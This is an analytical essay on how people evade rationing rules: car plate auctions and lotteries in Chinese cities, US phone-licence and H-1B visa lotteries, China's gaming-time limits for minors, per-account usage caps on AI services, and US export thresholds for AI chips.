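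The average winning bid in Shanghai's auction rose from about 23,000 yuan in January 2008 to over 92,000 in March 2013, more than the price of many small cars. Li estimates that the auction prevented about 1.4 million car sales between 2008 and 2012. Shanghai had fewer than half as many vehicles as Beijing, despite having more households and higher incomes. Much of the difference is probably because Shanghai began to limit plates before most people could afford a car.

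A lottery creates an incentive to resell plates that an auction largely avoids. Suppose there are two plates and ten people, who would pay 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000 yuan for one. An auction gives the plates to the people who value them at 90,000 and 100,000. Nobody who missed out would pay more than 80,000, so neither winner has a reason to sell. A lottery might give a plate to the person who values it at 30,000 and none to the person who would pay 100,000. Both would then gain from a sale at any price in between. An article from CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, points out that only the ban on transfers prevents such deals, and the black market shows that many people ignore it.

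Auctioning plates deals with resale, but someone who won't pay 90,000 yuan for a Shanghai plate may still register a car in a neighbouring province. Li found anecdotal reports of this in Shanghai too, although the city keeps out-of-town cars off major roads at rush hour.

In the example, the plates are worth 190,000 yuan to their holders under the auction and an average of 110,000 under the lottery. The difference of 80,000 is the loss from giving plates to people who value them less. But the people who will pay most for a plate tend to be richer, drive farther and buy cars that use more fuel, so the average car in an auction city causes more pollution and congestion. If the auction's winners caused 20,000 yuan more harm in total than the lottery's, the lottery's net disadvantage would shrink to 60,000.

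*Better Lucky Than Rich* (Li, 2018) compared the cost of misallocating plates through Beijing's lottery with the benefit of less pollution and congestion. Lottery plates have no legal price, so Li used car sales and incomes in four cities, including Shanghai, to estimate what people would pay for one. The 2014 draft put the cost of misallocation at nearly 43 billion yuan for 2012 and the benefit at 7 billion, a net loss of almost 36 billion. The published version lowered the net loss to 30 billion yuan, or nearly $5 billion. It also estimated that an auction in which all winners pay the same price would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on public transport subsidies.

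*The Welfare Cost of Beijings Lottery Policy* asked people in the lottery directly what they would pay for a plate. Losers gave an average of 10,000 yuan, which implies a total loss of 26 billion yuan for the 2.6 million people who failed to win in 2016. This leaves out the value of cleaner air and faster traffic. The study estimates that switching to an auction would gain about 20 billion yuan a year. Answers to hypothetical questions are not very reliable, but both methods give a large loss. Illegal trading recovers some of it, but not much if the costs of trading use up most of the gains.

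The argument for a lottery is that it is fairer than an auction. In 2012, households with incomes above 144,000 yuan made up less than 4 per cent of Beijing's households but more than 20 per cent of its new-car buyers, and an auction would probably have raised their share. In a 2013 survey of 800 people, nearly 70 per cent said the lottery needed improvement, but only 7.7 per cent of those critics wanted to replace it with an auction, while 41.5 per cent wanted a mixture of the two. Guangzhou, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen all adopted mixed systems, which give some plates to people who would be outbid in any auction and let the most eager buyers pay the city rather than a lottery winner.

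Singapore was the first country to restrict plates, according to *A Review of Beijing's Vehicle Lottery* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2014). Since 1990, car buyers there have bid for certificates of entitlement, each allowing one vehicle on the road for ten years. A family that can afford it may buy a second certificate, but another bidder then goes without, so the number of cars stays the same.

Singapore can reduce the number of cars by issuing fewer certificates than expire. Beijing has less room to do this. The holder of a petrol plate can transfer it to a new car any number of times (北京日报, *今年北京首期油车指标摇号结果出炉，超五成指标被无车家庭摇中*, 2026). The city can slow growth in the number of cars by issuing fewer new plates, but most plates already in use will remain for as long as their owners want to keep a car.

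## Lotteries for US phone licences and work visas

Winners of Beijing's plate lottery got around its rules after the draw by selling or renting out their plates. People can also get around a lottery before the draw by arranging to be entered more than once. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an entry costs and how the organiser counts entrants. The United States has run two large lotteries with very cheap entry, one for mobile phone licences and one for skilled-work visas. It replaced the licence lottery with auctions. It kept the visa lottery but changed what counts as one entrant, and yearly figures show how applicants responded.

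### Cellular licences

In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, had to choose the companies that would run the first cellular networks. At first it compared rival plans in hearings, but these were slow and the differences between plans could be trivial. One applicant won Los Angeles because it proposed 24 radio cells rather than 23, according to an opinion piece in RCR Wireless, a trade paper. The FCC had no power to hold auctions, so it turned to lotteries, which were faster (Gregson, 1997, *Auction Band Plays On as FCC Tries to Tune Licensing Sour Notes*). It adopted lottery rules in 1984 and had held draws for all the rural markets by 1991, according to a later FCC order.

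Entry cost little compared with the prize. The filing fee for some licences was $200, RCR Wireless reports. Suppose a licence is worth $1 million and 1,000 people apply. Each application is worth $1,000 on average, and entering remains profitable until there are 5,000 applicants, whose fees add up to the full value of the licence. Applicants don't need to know how to run a phone network, because the winner can sell the licence to a company that does.

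Firms known as application mills produced the paperwork in bulk and, according to Gregson, made millions before the draws took place. They earned money on every application, so they could profit whoever won. Winners could make even more. One group that won the Cape Cod licence in 1989 soon sold it to the telephone company Southwestern Bell for $41 million. According to an FCC paper on licence sales, the original holders had acquired all cellular licences for free.

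The FCC tried to stop people from getting several chances in the same draw. The RCR Wireless opinion piece argues that these efforts encouraged other abuses, including "greenmail", in which someone challenges an application to be paid to drop the challenge. The lottery rules made this worse because the FCC drew again from the remaining applicants if a challenge disqualified the winner, which gave every loser a reason to object.

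Landline companies often avoided the lottery. The FCC reserved one block of licences for them, and companies that served the same area could agree to submit a single application, which then won the licence because it had no rival.

Congress gave the FCC power to auction licences in a law signed on 10 August 1993. Competing applications filed from 26 July onwards went to auction, while the FCC kept the lottery for earlier ones. Because the cut-off came before the signing, nobody could get into the lottery by rushing to apply once the law had passed. In Beijing, by contrast, car buyers rushed to beat the quota in the week before it began.

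The Congressional Budget Office later found that auctions had assigned licences faster and at lower cost than hearings or lotteries. They raised $8 billion between 1994 and 1996. An auction also removes the reason to enter more than once, because ten identical bids are no more likely to be the highest than one.

### Four employers, one worker

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs, mostly in computing. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Jobs at universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt.

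Until 2020, employers had to prepare a full petition for each worker before US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) drew lots. Now they first submit a short online registration, which initially cost $10, and file a petition only if that registration is selected. Each spring's draw is for the fiscal year that starts in October, so the first draw under this system, in 2020, was for fiscal year 2021.

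This saved losing employers a lot of paperwork, but it also made an extra entry almost free. A company could register each worker only once. However, several companies could register the same worker, and USCIS drew registrations rather than people. If each of n registrations has an independent chance p of winning, the worker's chance of winning at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 25 per cent chance per entry, four entries give 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent, for $40 in fees.

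Extra entries raise some workers' chances by lowering everyone else's. Suppose 400 workers compete for 100 visas. With one entry each, they all have a 25 per cent chance. If 100 of them get four entries each, their chance rises to about 51 per cent and everyone else's falls to about 16 per cent, assuming USCIS draws until it has chosen 100 different people. If the other 300 then each find three more employers to register them, all 400 are back at 25 per cent, but USCIS has to handle 1,600 registrations instead of 400.

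Having several registrations did not in itself break the rules, since an engineer may have two real job offers. It was evasion if employers worked together to improve a worker's odds. A registration alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but what employers did after winning gives a clue. In its October 2023 proposal to change the lottery, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, reported that in each of three years employers filed petitions for only 27 to 37 per cent of the winning registrations for workers who had several.

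Some of that shortfall would occur without any abuse, because a worker who wins twice needs only one petition. In the example with a 25 per cent chance, workers with four entries win once on average, but only 68 per cent of them win at all. If employers filed one petition for each winner, they would use 68 per cent of the winning registrations. The actual rate was about half that, which suggests many of the employers had no real job to offer.

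The practice grew quickly. For 2021, 700 workers had five or more registrations, according to the National Law Review. Two years later 9,155 did, and one had more than 83. Fragomen's *USCIS Received Record Number of Eligible Registrations* (2023), a law firm's summary of the official figures, shows that workers with several registrations accounted for 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations for 2024. By late April 2023 USCIS had selected 14.6 per cent of them. At that rate, a worker with four entries had a 47 per cent chance of selection.

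### Drawing people instead of registrations

DHS fixed this with *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule that took effect just before the draw for 2025. USCIS now enters each worker once, however many employers register them, so extra sham offers no longer improve a worker's chances. If the worker wins, every employer that registered them may file a petition, which lets a worker with two real offers choose between them.

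For this to work, USCIS has to recognise the same person in different registrations. On the old form, an employer could leave out the passport number by stating that the worker had no passport. The new rule requires a valid passport or travel document and allows only one per worker, even for people with two nationalities. DHS first proposed to accept only passports. It made no exception for stateless people because an exception would have let an employer enter the same person twice, once with a passport and once as stateless. After public comments, DHS allowed stateless people and refugees to use another document, provided it is the one they would travel on.

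USCIS's yearly counts, rounded to the nearest thousand, show a sharp change. The third column counts eligible registrations rather than workers.

| Fiscal year | All registrations | Registrations for workers with more than one | USCIS draws | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 274,000 | 28,000 | Registrations | $10 |
| 2022 | 309,000 | 90,000 | Registrations | $10 |
| 2023 | 484,000 | 165,000 | Registrations | $10 |
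| 2024 | 781,000 | 409,000 | Registrations | $10 |
| 2025 | 480,000 | 47,000 | People | $10 |
| 2026 | 344,000 | 8,000 | People | $215 |

In the first year of the new system, registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 88 per cent. The fee was still $10, so it can't explain the drop. Weaker demand for labour can't explain it either, because USCIS counted about 446,000 different workers for 2024 and 442,000 for 2025, a fall of only 1 per cent. Over the same period, the average number of registrations per worker dropped from 1.70 to 1.06.

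Fear of prosecution is harder to rule out. In April 2023, after the record draw, USCIS said it had begun investigating possible abuse and was preparing to refer cases to law enforcement. Employers knew this when they registered workers a year later. This threat and the redesigned draw should both have reduced duplicate entries, and the national totals can't separate their effects. But the redesign probably accounted for most of the drop, since it removed the benefit of a duplicate even for employers who were sure they wouldn't be caught.

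The cause of the next year's fall is less clear. For 2026 the fee rose to $215, and the number of different workers registered dropped by about a quarter, to 336,000. The accounting firm EY suggested the higher fee as a possible reason for fewer registrations, but employers may also have wanted fewer foreign workers that year.

A higher fee does help with an abuse that remains possible when the lottery draws workers rather than registrations. An employer with one vacancy and little preference about who fills it can register ten different workers. If each has a 25 per cent chance, at least one will win 94 per cent of the time. DHS does not accept these as genuine job offers, but it doesn't examine registrations before the draw. The ten entries used to cost $100 and now cost $2,150.

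### More entries for better-paid workers

The draw for 2027, held in March 2026, brought back multiple entries, this time as official policy. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker one to four entries, depending on how the offered pay compares with four official wage levels for the occupation and area. DHS estimated that the chance of selection would be 15 per cent at the lowest level and 31, 46 and 61 per cent at the next three, compared with about 30 per cent for everyone in an equal draw.

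DHS's estimate for the top level is too high. It assumed for simplicity that four entries give a worker four times the chance of one, but a worker can win only once, so each extra entry adds less than the one before. Applying the formula above to DHS's figures for the share of workers at each level gives chances of about 17, 31, 43 and 52 per cent.

The new system still discourages duplicate registrations. If several employers register the same worker, USCIS uses the lowest wage level among the registrations, so an extra one can reduce the worker's odds but never improve them.

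Employers now have a reason to make a job seem higher-level than it is. Because the levels depend on local pay, the same salary can rank low in a big city and high in a small town. Commenters on the proposal warned that an employer could register a job in a low-wage town and later move the worker to the city. It could also choose an occupation with lower typical pay, or offer a high hourly wage for very few hours.

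DHS requires the petition to match the registration, and it can reject a later petition if the employer seems to have changed the job to game the draw. An employer with work in several places must use the lowest level that applies. But an employer that really moves a job to a cheaper town, and keeps it there at the same salary, breaks no rule. This is avoidance, since it improves the worker's odds without raising anyone's pay. Comparing forms also can't reveal a worker who secretly returns part of the salary. DHS treated such repayments as an existing problem outside the scope of the rule.

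Employers can also turn to visas that have no cap, such as those for transfers within a company or for people of extraordinary ability.

USCIS announced in July 2026 that it had reached the 2027 cap and would not hold a second draw, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026). Some of the largest users of the visa had cut back. EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026) reports that, among Indian technology firms, Infosys submitted only 759 registrations and Tata Consultancy Services 284. Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) links such cuts to rising costs and notes that the firms were relying more on local hiring, visa extensions and workers who already held the visa. The weighted draw began in the same season as a much larger fee, so these figures can't separate their effects.

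President Trump imposed that fee, $100,000 for certain workers hired from abroad, in September 2025. A federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). A court in Massachusetts later struck it down. On 24 July 2026 an appeals court refused to reinstate it during the government's appeal, which left it unenforceable, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

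A month later, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a broader charge, which would add $103,265 to every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for workers already in the country. Employers would pay only after winning, so an extra entry would still be cheap, but employers unwilling to pay the charge would have little reason to enter. If the charge reduced demand below the cap, USCIS would not need a lottery, and price would decide who gets a visa.

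### Lotteries for AI

No one appears to have proposed allocating AI licences or public computing time by lottery, so multiple entry is still a hypothetical problem. If the entrants were companies, it would be harder to prevent than in the H-1B lottery. A developer could enter through ten subsidiaries, each with its own registration number. To count them as one entrant, the organiser would need to know who controls each company, which is harder to check than a passport.

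## Limits per account: gaming hours in China and usage caps on AI services

Many online services limit use per account rather than per person. A service can measure how long an account is used to play a game or how many questions are sent from it to an AI model, but it can't see who is using it. If the limit is two hours a day per account, a person with three accounts gets six hours. Someone whose own account has a strict limit can borrow a less restricted one.

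A limit per account therefore works only as well as accounts are tied to individual people. China ties them unusually closely, to keep children from playing online games for too long. AI companies limit accounts mainly to control their costs, and have usually known much less about their users.

### Ninety minutes a day, then three hours a week

China's press regulator limited online gaming for people under 18 in November 2019 and tightened the limits in September 2021. *People's Republic of China Legal Update* (Xiao, 2021) compares the two rules.

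| | From November 2019 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 1.5 hours a day | None |
| Friday | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Weekends | 3 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Public holidays | 3 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Permitted times | 8 am to 10 pm | 8 pm to 9 pm |
| Players who have not proved their identity | One-hour trial per device every 15 days | No access |

If the three-hour daily limit of 2019 applied to weekends as well as public holidays, the weekly maximum fell from 13.5 hours to 3. Some researchers apply that limit only to public holidays, which would make the earlier maximum 10.5 hours.

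Both rules require players to register under their real names. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* describes how companies check these registrations against a national database and log minors out when their time is up. Since each child has only one identity, these checks make it hard for a child to open a second account.

The fixed hour in the 2021 rule closes another gap. Under the 2019 rule, each company monitored its own players, so a child who had used up 90 minutes with one company could in principle start again with another. If every company is open to minors only from 8 pm to 9 pm, a child can't get extra time by switching companies.

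Children can still get around the rule in several ways. It doesn't cover offline games or games on foreign servers. A parent can hand over an adult account or forget to log out of one, and children can buy adult accounts online. Xiao notes that the 2021 rule did not explicitly require companies to check players' faces, which is the obvious way to catch a child using an adult's account.

### Seven billion hours of play

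The largest study of the 2019 rule found no sign that it worked. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, used automatic usage records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playing time. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in mainland China, across more than a million games, over 22 weeks, half before the rule took effect and half after. They included 2.4 billion player profiles, which is more than China's population because each person has a separate profile for every game they play.

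Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as at least four hours a day on at least six days in a week. On average, 0.77 per cent of profiles met that threshold before the rule and 0.88 per cent afterwards. Mean playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

They do not conclude that the rule backfired. Before looking at the data, they had decided to treat a change as meaningful only if it at least doubled or halved the odds of heavy play, and the odds rose by just 14 per cent. Over the same weeks, heavy play increased more in Sweden, Poland, Russia and other countries.

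The researchers also looked for signs of circumvention. New installations fell from 127 million a week to 119 million, so players had not rushed to create extra accounts. The study also followed 10,000 regular players who had started out in China, including any who later appeared to be abroad, since they could be using a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise their location. This group did not cut back after the rule either.

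The study's main weakness is that the rule applies only to minors, but Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, said that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Unity's records, and the rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the share of profiles playing heavily would have fallen only from 0.77 to 0.72 per cent. Larger changes happen in countries with no new rule, so the study could have missed the effect even if the rule had worked completely.

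The threshold for heavy play is also high, at 24 hours a week in a single game. A teenager's cut from 20 hours to 10 would not show up as a change, and a teenager who split 30 hours equally between two games would not count as a heavy player.

Unity's records come mainly from small developers, which may be less able than Tencent to check who their players are. In April 2023 officials in Xiamen found that minors' accounts could be used to play and spend money on three games after 10:30 at night on a small local company's platform, according to a case report by the city's enforcement team. Some children may have moved from big games to small ones like these, which would leave heavy play in Unity's records unchanged or raise it.

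Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their results is that the policy was ineffective. But a rule that worked well on minors, especially in the most popular games, could have produced the same totals.

When reviewers asked them to repeat the analysis for the 2021 rule, they again found no fall in the share of profiles playing heavily, which rose from 0.44 to 0.59 per cent. These data also do not separate minors from adults, but other researchers have studied the 2021 rule with data that do.

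### Borrowed accounts after 2021

The industry's own figures suggest that young people played less under the stricter rule. Minors spent 88 per cent less time on Tencent's games in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Beijing bums out billions of Chinese game playing kids*. A year later a government-run industry association called gaming addiction among minors "basically resolved", as The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reported. The association's evidence was that more than 75 per cent of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, up only about eight percentage points from 68 per cent before the rule took full effect.

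Tencent can count as minors only the players it knows to be minors, so a boy who moves to his grandmother's account reduces the total as much as one who stops playing. The 88 per cent fall therefore shows that children largely stopped using their own accounts, but not how many of them stopped playing.

In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 430 pupils three months after the rule began. All had previously played for at least two hours a day. When they wanted to play but couldn't, 14 per cent used a relative's identity and 3 per cent rented an account. In other reports from parents and pupils, about a third of minors used a parent's account.

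Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that everyone in this sample had already been breaking the 2019 rule. Two hours a day is 14 hours a week, just over the 2019 maximum, so these children already had practice at getting around a limit.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) replied in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* with results for 2,715 pupils, whether or not they were heavy players. They reported that 93.6 per cent complied and that average playing time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. That compliance rate is hard to reconcile with an average of 44 minutes a day, which is about five hours a week, well above the legal limit of three. Offline games may explain some of the difference, and some pupils may have been unwilling to admit that they borrowed an account.

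The best evidence comes from a national household survey that asked about gaming both before and after the rule. Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, used it for a difference-in-differences comparison of minors with young adults. A working-paper version of Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* gives detailed estimates for high-school pupils aged 16 to 19:

| | Average before the rule | Estimated effect on minors |
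|---|---|---|
| Time online | 259 minutes a day | −56 minutes |
| Play any games | 58% | −10 to −11 points |
| Play games every day | 24% | −8 to −9 points |

Full compliance would have ended daily online gaming among minors, but the share who played daily fell by only about a third. Some of the remaining daily players may have chosen offline games, which are legal. In the wider sample that includes young people who had left school, gaming fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The working paper described compliance as high, but the published version calls it "substantial but incomplete", which fits the numbers better.

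The comparison may understate the effect, because many popular games are team games. An 18-year-old whose younger classmates can no longer play may play less too, which would narrow the gap between the two groups.

App revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on what teenagers admit. In Wang's study of popular iPhone apps, revenue from games rated for ages nine and over fell by about 12 per cent after the rule, compared with apps that weren't games. Revenue from games in the other three age categories did not change significantly. A child who kept spending through a parent's account would not reduce revenue, so the fall suggests that some children stopped or cut back. But the fall appeared in only one category, and the revenue figures are estimates.

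The 2021 rule therefore probably reduced gaming, but by far less than 88 per cent. Average playing time fell by 28 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, and Wang estimates that daily play fell by about a third. Another survey, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, also found that playing time fell among rural adolescents.

It is unclear whether this achieved the government's purpose. More than half of the heavy players in the 2024 study watched short videos when they could not play. Wang found that minors still spent almost an hour less online each day, but found no detectable improvement in their marks or physical health and no clear increase in study time.

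### Checking the face behind the account

In July 2021, before that year's rule, Tencent introduced a face-check system called Midnight Patrol in more than 60 games to stop minors from playing between 10 pm and 8 am on their parents' accounts or devices. Fortune (2021) reported that Tencent would treat anyone who refused or failed the check as a minor and log them out.

A face check links the person holding the phone to the name on the account, but only at that moment, so a willing parent can pass it and hand the phone back to the child. Companies can repeat the check during play, but this also interrupts adults, who are the great majority of players.

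Services that rent out adult accounts have survived these checks. TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025) describes a database of accounts that Tencent suspects of being for rent. Users of these accounts must verify their identity on the device within three minutes or face restrictions. Tencent had used this system more than eight million times in about half a year. That figure indicates the scale of enforcement but not how many children the checks caught.

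By summer 2026 Tencent had added voice recognition, age estimation and software to detect one person playing for someone else, according to Deep News' *Tencent Gaming Unveils Enhanced 2026 Summer Youth Protection Initiative*. The company now collects biometric data from many adults as well, to enforce a limit on children.

### Usage caps on AI services

AI companies limit accounts for different reasons. Many charge subscribers a flat monthly price, but every answer uses computing power, so a subscriber who uses the service constantly can cost the company far more than they pay. A usage cap limits that loss. It also shares out computing power at busy times, when one person's heavy use slows the service for others.

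A cap with a short period prevents sudden peaks but allows heavy, steady use. If it resets every five hours, a week contains 33 full periods. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, might use ten of them, while a program that runs day and night, or a group sharing the account in shifts, can use all 33. A weekly cap equal to the allowance for 15 periods would not affect the office worker, but it would cut the round-the-clock program's use by more than half. People sharing an account would have to divide that same fixed amount among themselves.

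In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to the existing five-hour ones on its paid Claude subscriptions. When it announced them, the company said some subscribers were running its coding tool continuously and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers, and let subscribers on its most expensive plans buy more usage at its normal metered rates.

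A $200 subscription can provide use worth tens of thousands of dollars at metered prices, which is why people resell access. A reseller can buy subscriptions, sell the use at half the metered price and still make a large profit. A weekly cap reduces that profit by limiting how much use each subscription provides.

Outside tools can drain a subscription just as account sharing does. An automated agent may send requests for hours while its owner does something else. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside programs that presented themselves as its own coding tool to use a customer's subscription. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover use through outside agents such as OpenClaw, though customers could still pay for that use based on volume. The dispute was over what the flat price included. Identity checks would have made no difference, because these customers were personally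 using accounts they had paid for.

A customer who reaches the weekly cap can also buy a second subscription. This resembles buying a second car to get around a driving ban, but it undermines the cap's purpose much less because the company receives a second payment. Limits on free accounts are easier to evade, since extra accounts cost almost nothing.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

A per-account cap may control costs fairly well but do little against an organisation with thousands of accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, their aim was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and can save training compute. AI companies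 routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic said these accounts broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign, 3.4 million in Moonshot's and 150,000 in DeepSeek's, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the total.

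Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. A person who asked 20 questions a day would reach that number in five weeks. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but a cap low enough to stop the average account would also stop many ordinary customers. To detect such a campaign, a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

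The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check them without its records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI separately told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible, but it also comes from a competitor and doesn't concern the other two companies.

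Anthropic said that the campaigns reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which stand between the provider and the real user. Criminals use resellers too. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI agents. Its officials wrote that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model directly.)

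Resale weakens bans as well as usage caps. When an attacker uses a resold account to try to break into computers, the provider can ban only that account, and the attacker can continue through another. The officials didn't say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, which anyone can download and run without an account. Closing down the resellers would push some attackers to open models rather than stop them.

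### Identity checks, payment cards and meters

The main ways providers can make extra accounts less useful are checking each user's identity, limiting the number of accounts per payment card, and charging for every unit of use.

An identity check lets a service limit use by person, much as the passport requirement let the H-1B lottery select by person. It makes opening thousands of accounts in invented names difficult. China's experience shows that it works less well against people who lend or rent out real identities, and that companies then demand more intrusive proof. Users have to trust the provider with documents or images of their faces, which criminals may steal. They also can no longer ask an AI model about an illness or a legal problem anonymously. People with no accepted document lose access unless the provider makes an exception, which others can exploit.

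Limiting each payment card to one account is cheaper and requires less personal information. It stops casual users from opening five accounts to get five free trials. But many people have several cards, and a business can obtain many more. The limit also blocks honest customers, such as family members who share a card, and people who have no card, many of whom are poor or young.

Metered pricing removes the advantage of extra accounts without requiring the provider to identify anyone. If each request costs five cents, a customer pays $500 for 10,000 requests whether they come from one account or a hundred. Resellers have no discount to exploit, as long as everyone pays the same price and there is no free allowance. The provider can also stop worrying about outside tools. Metered pricing is harder on customers with little money, who may ration their own use, and on those who find it hard to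 predict their bills. A flat subscription with a cap avoids both problems.

Charging by use does not work, however, when the purpose is to keep certain people out. At the same illustrative five cents each, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000, far less than the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for renting the chips for one very large training run. An AI company that wants a competitor's outputs can easily afford that, and so can some criminals. Charging by the hour would not achieve the aim of China's gaming rule either, because a child whose parents were willing to pay could play all night.

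Providers can combine these methods by requiring little proof of identity for small amounts of use and more proof as use grows. This spares most customers intrusive checks, but it gives an organisation a reason to divide its work among many small accounts. The provider still has to look for accounts that act together, which means monitoring what customers do even if it never asks their names.

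## US limits on exports of AI chips

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. BIS says it aims to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Like AI companies that limit accounts without knowing who is really using them, the United States has trouble knowing who uses the chips, because a chip can change hands several times after its first sale and people in other countries can use it over the internet.

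The first rules limited how powerful each chip could be but not how many China could buy, so a Chinese company could have as many weaker chips as it could afford. Later rules limited the total computing power going to each country, then sales to China relative to American sales, and finally the computing power that data centres abroad provide to Chinese companies.

### The 2022 thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if it met two conditions. One was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

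The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share their results, and slow links leave them idle until the data arrives.

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that failed to meet one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later cut the link speed of the H100, which has more than three times the A100's processing performance, and sold the result as the H800. Both chips kept all of the processing speed that matters most for AI.

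This was avoidance, though Nvidia could fairly reply that BIS had chosen to allow chips with slower links. Good engineers could work around much of the handicap from the slower links. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which impressed many Western researchers, on 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed condition. A trade-law summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, describes the new rules as closing loopholes. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP), calculated as before, was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

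Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could have split a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and connected them in one package. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters had to at least notify BIS before selling chips in this tier to China.

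The A800 was now slightly over the limits and the H800 far over them. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which is an H100 with most of its processing capacity disabled. It also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, because the rule allowed chips not meant for data centres only if their TPP was below 4,800.

| Chip for China | What the rule measured | Threshold | Original chip | Chip for China |
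|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Link speed, GB/s | 600 | 600 (A100) | 400 |
| H800 (2023) | Link speed, GB/s | 600 | 900 (H100) | 400 |
| H20 (2023–24) | TPP | 2,400 | 15,824 (H100) | 2,368 |
| H20 (2023–24) | Performance density | 3.2 | 19.4 (H100) | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090D (2023) | TPP | 4,800 | 5,285 (RTX 4090) | About 4,700 |

Nvidia's H20 and RTX 4090D are a clear case of bunching, where an unusual number of products sit just on the lenient side of a threshold. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below its limit on total processing performance (TPP), and the RTX 4090D is about 2 per cent below its own. The cause of bunching can be hard to prove in other cases, but it is easier to establish here because Nvidia designed both chips for the Chinese market.

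The second rule reduced the processing performance of the chips sold to China more than the first did, despite the bunching. The H800 had all of the H100's processing performance, whereas the H20 had 15 per cent of it, so a Chinese company would need almost seven H20s to match one H100.

However, the rule did not count memory speed. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, more than the standard H100. Running a finished model, known as inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 did it well for a chip with so little processing performance. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 too, then agreed in July to grant licences.

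### The country quotas that never applied

Limits on sales to China do little if buyers in other countries can send the chips there. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address this with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but left eighteen allies largely free to buy them. Countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off, and most others got a quota.

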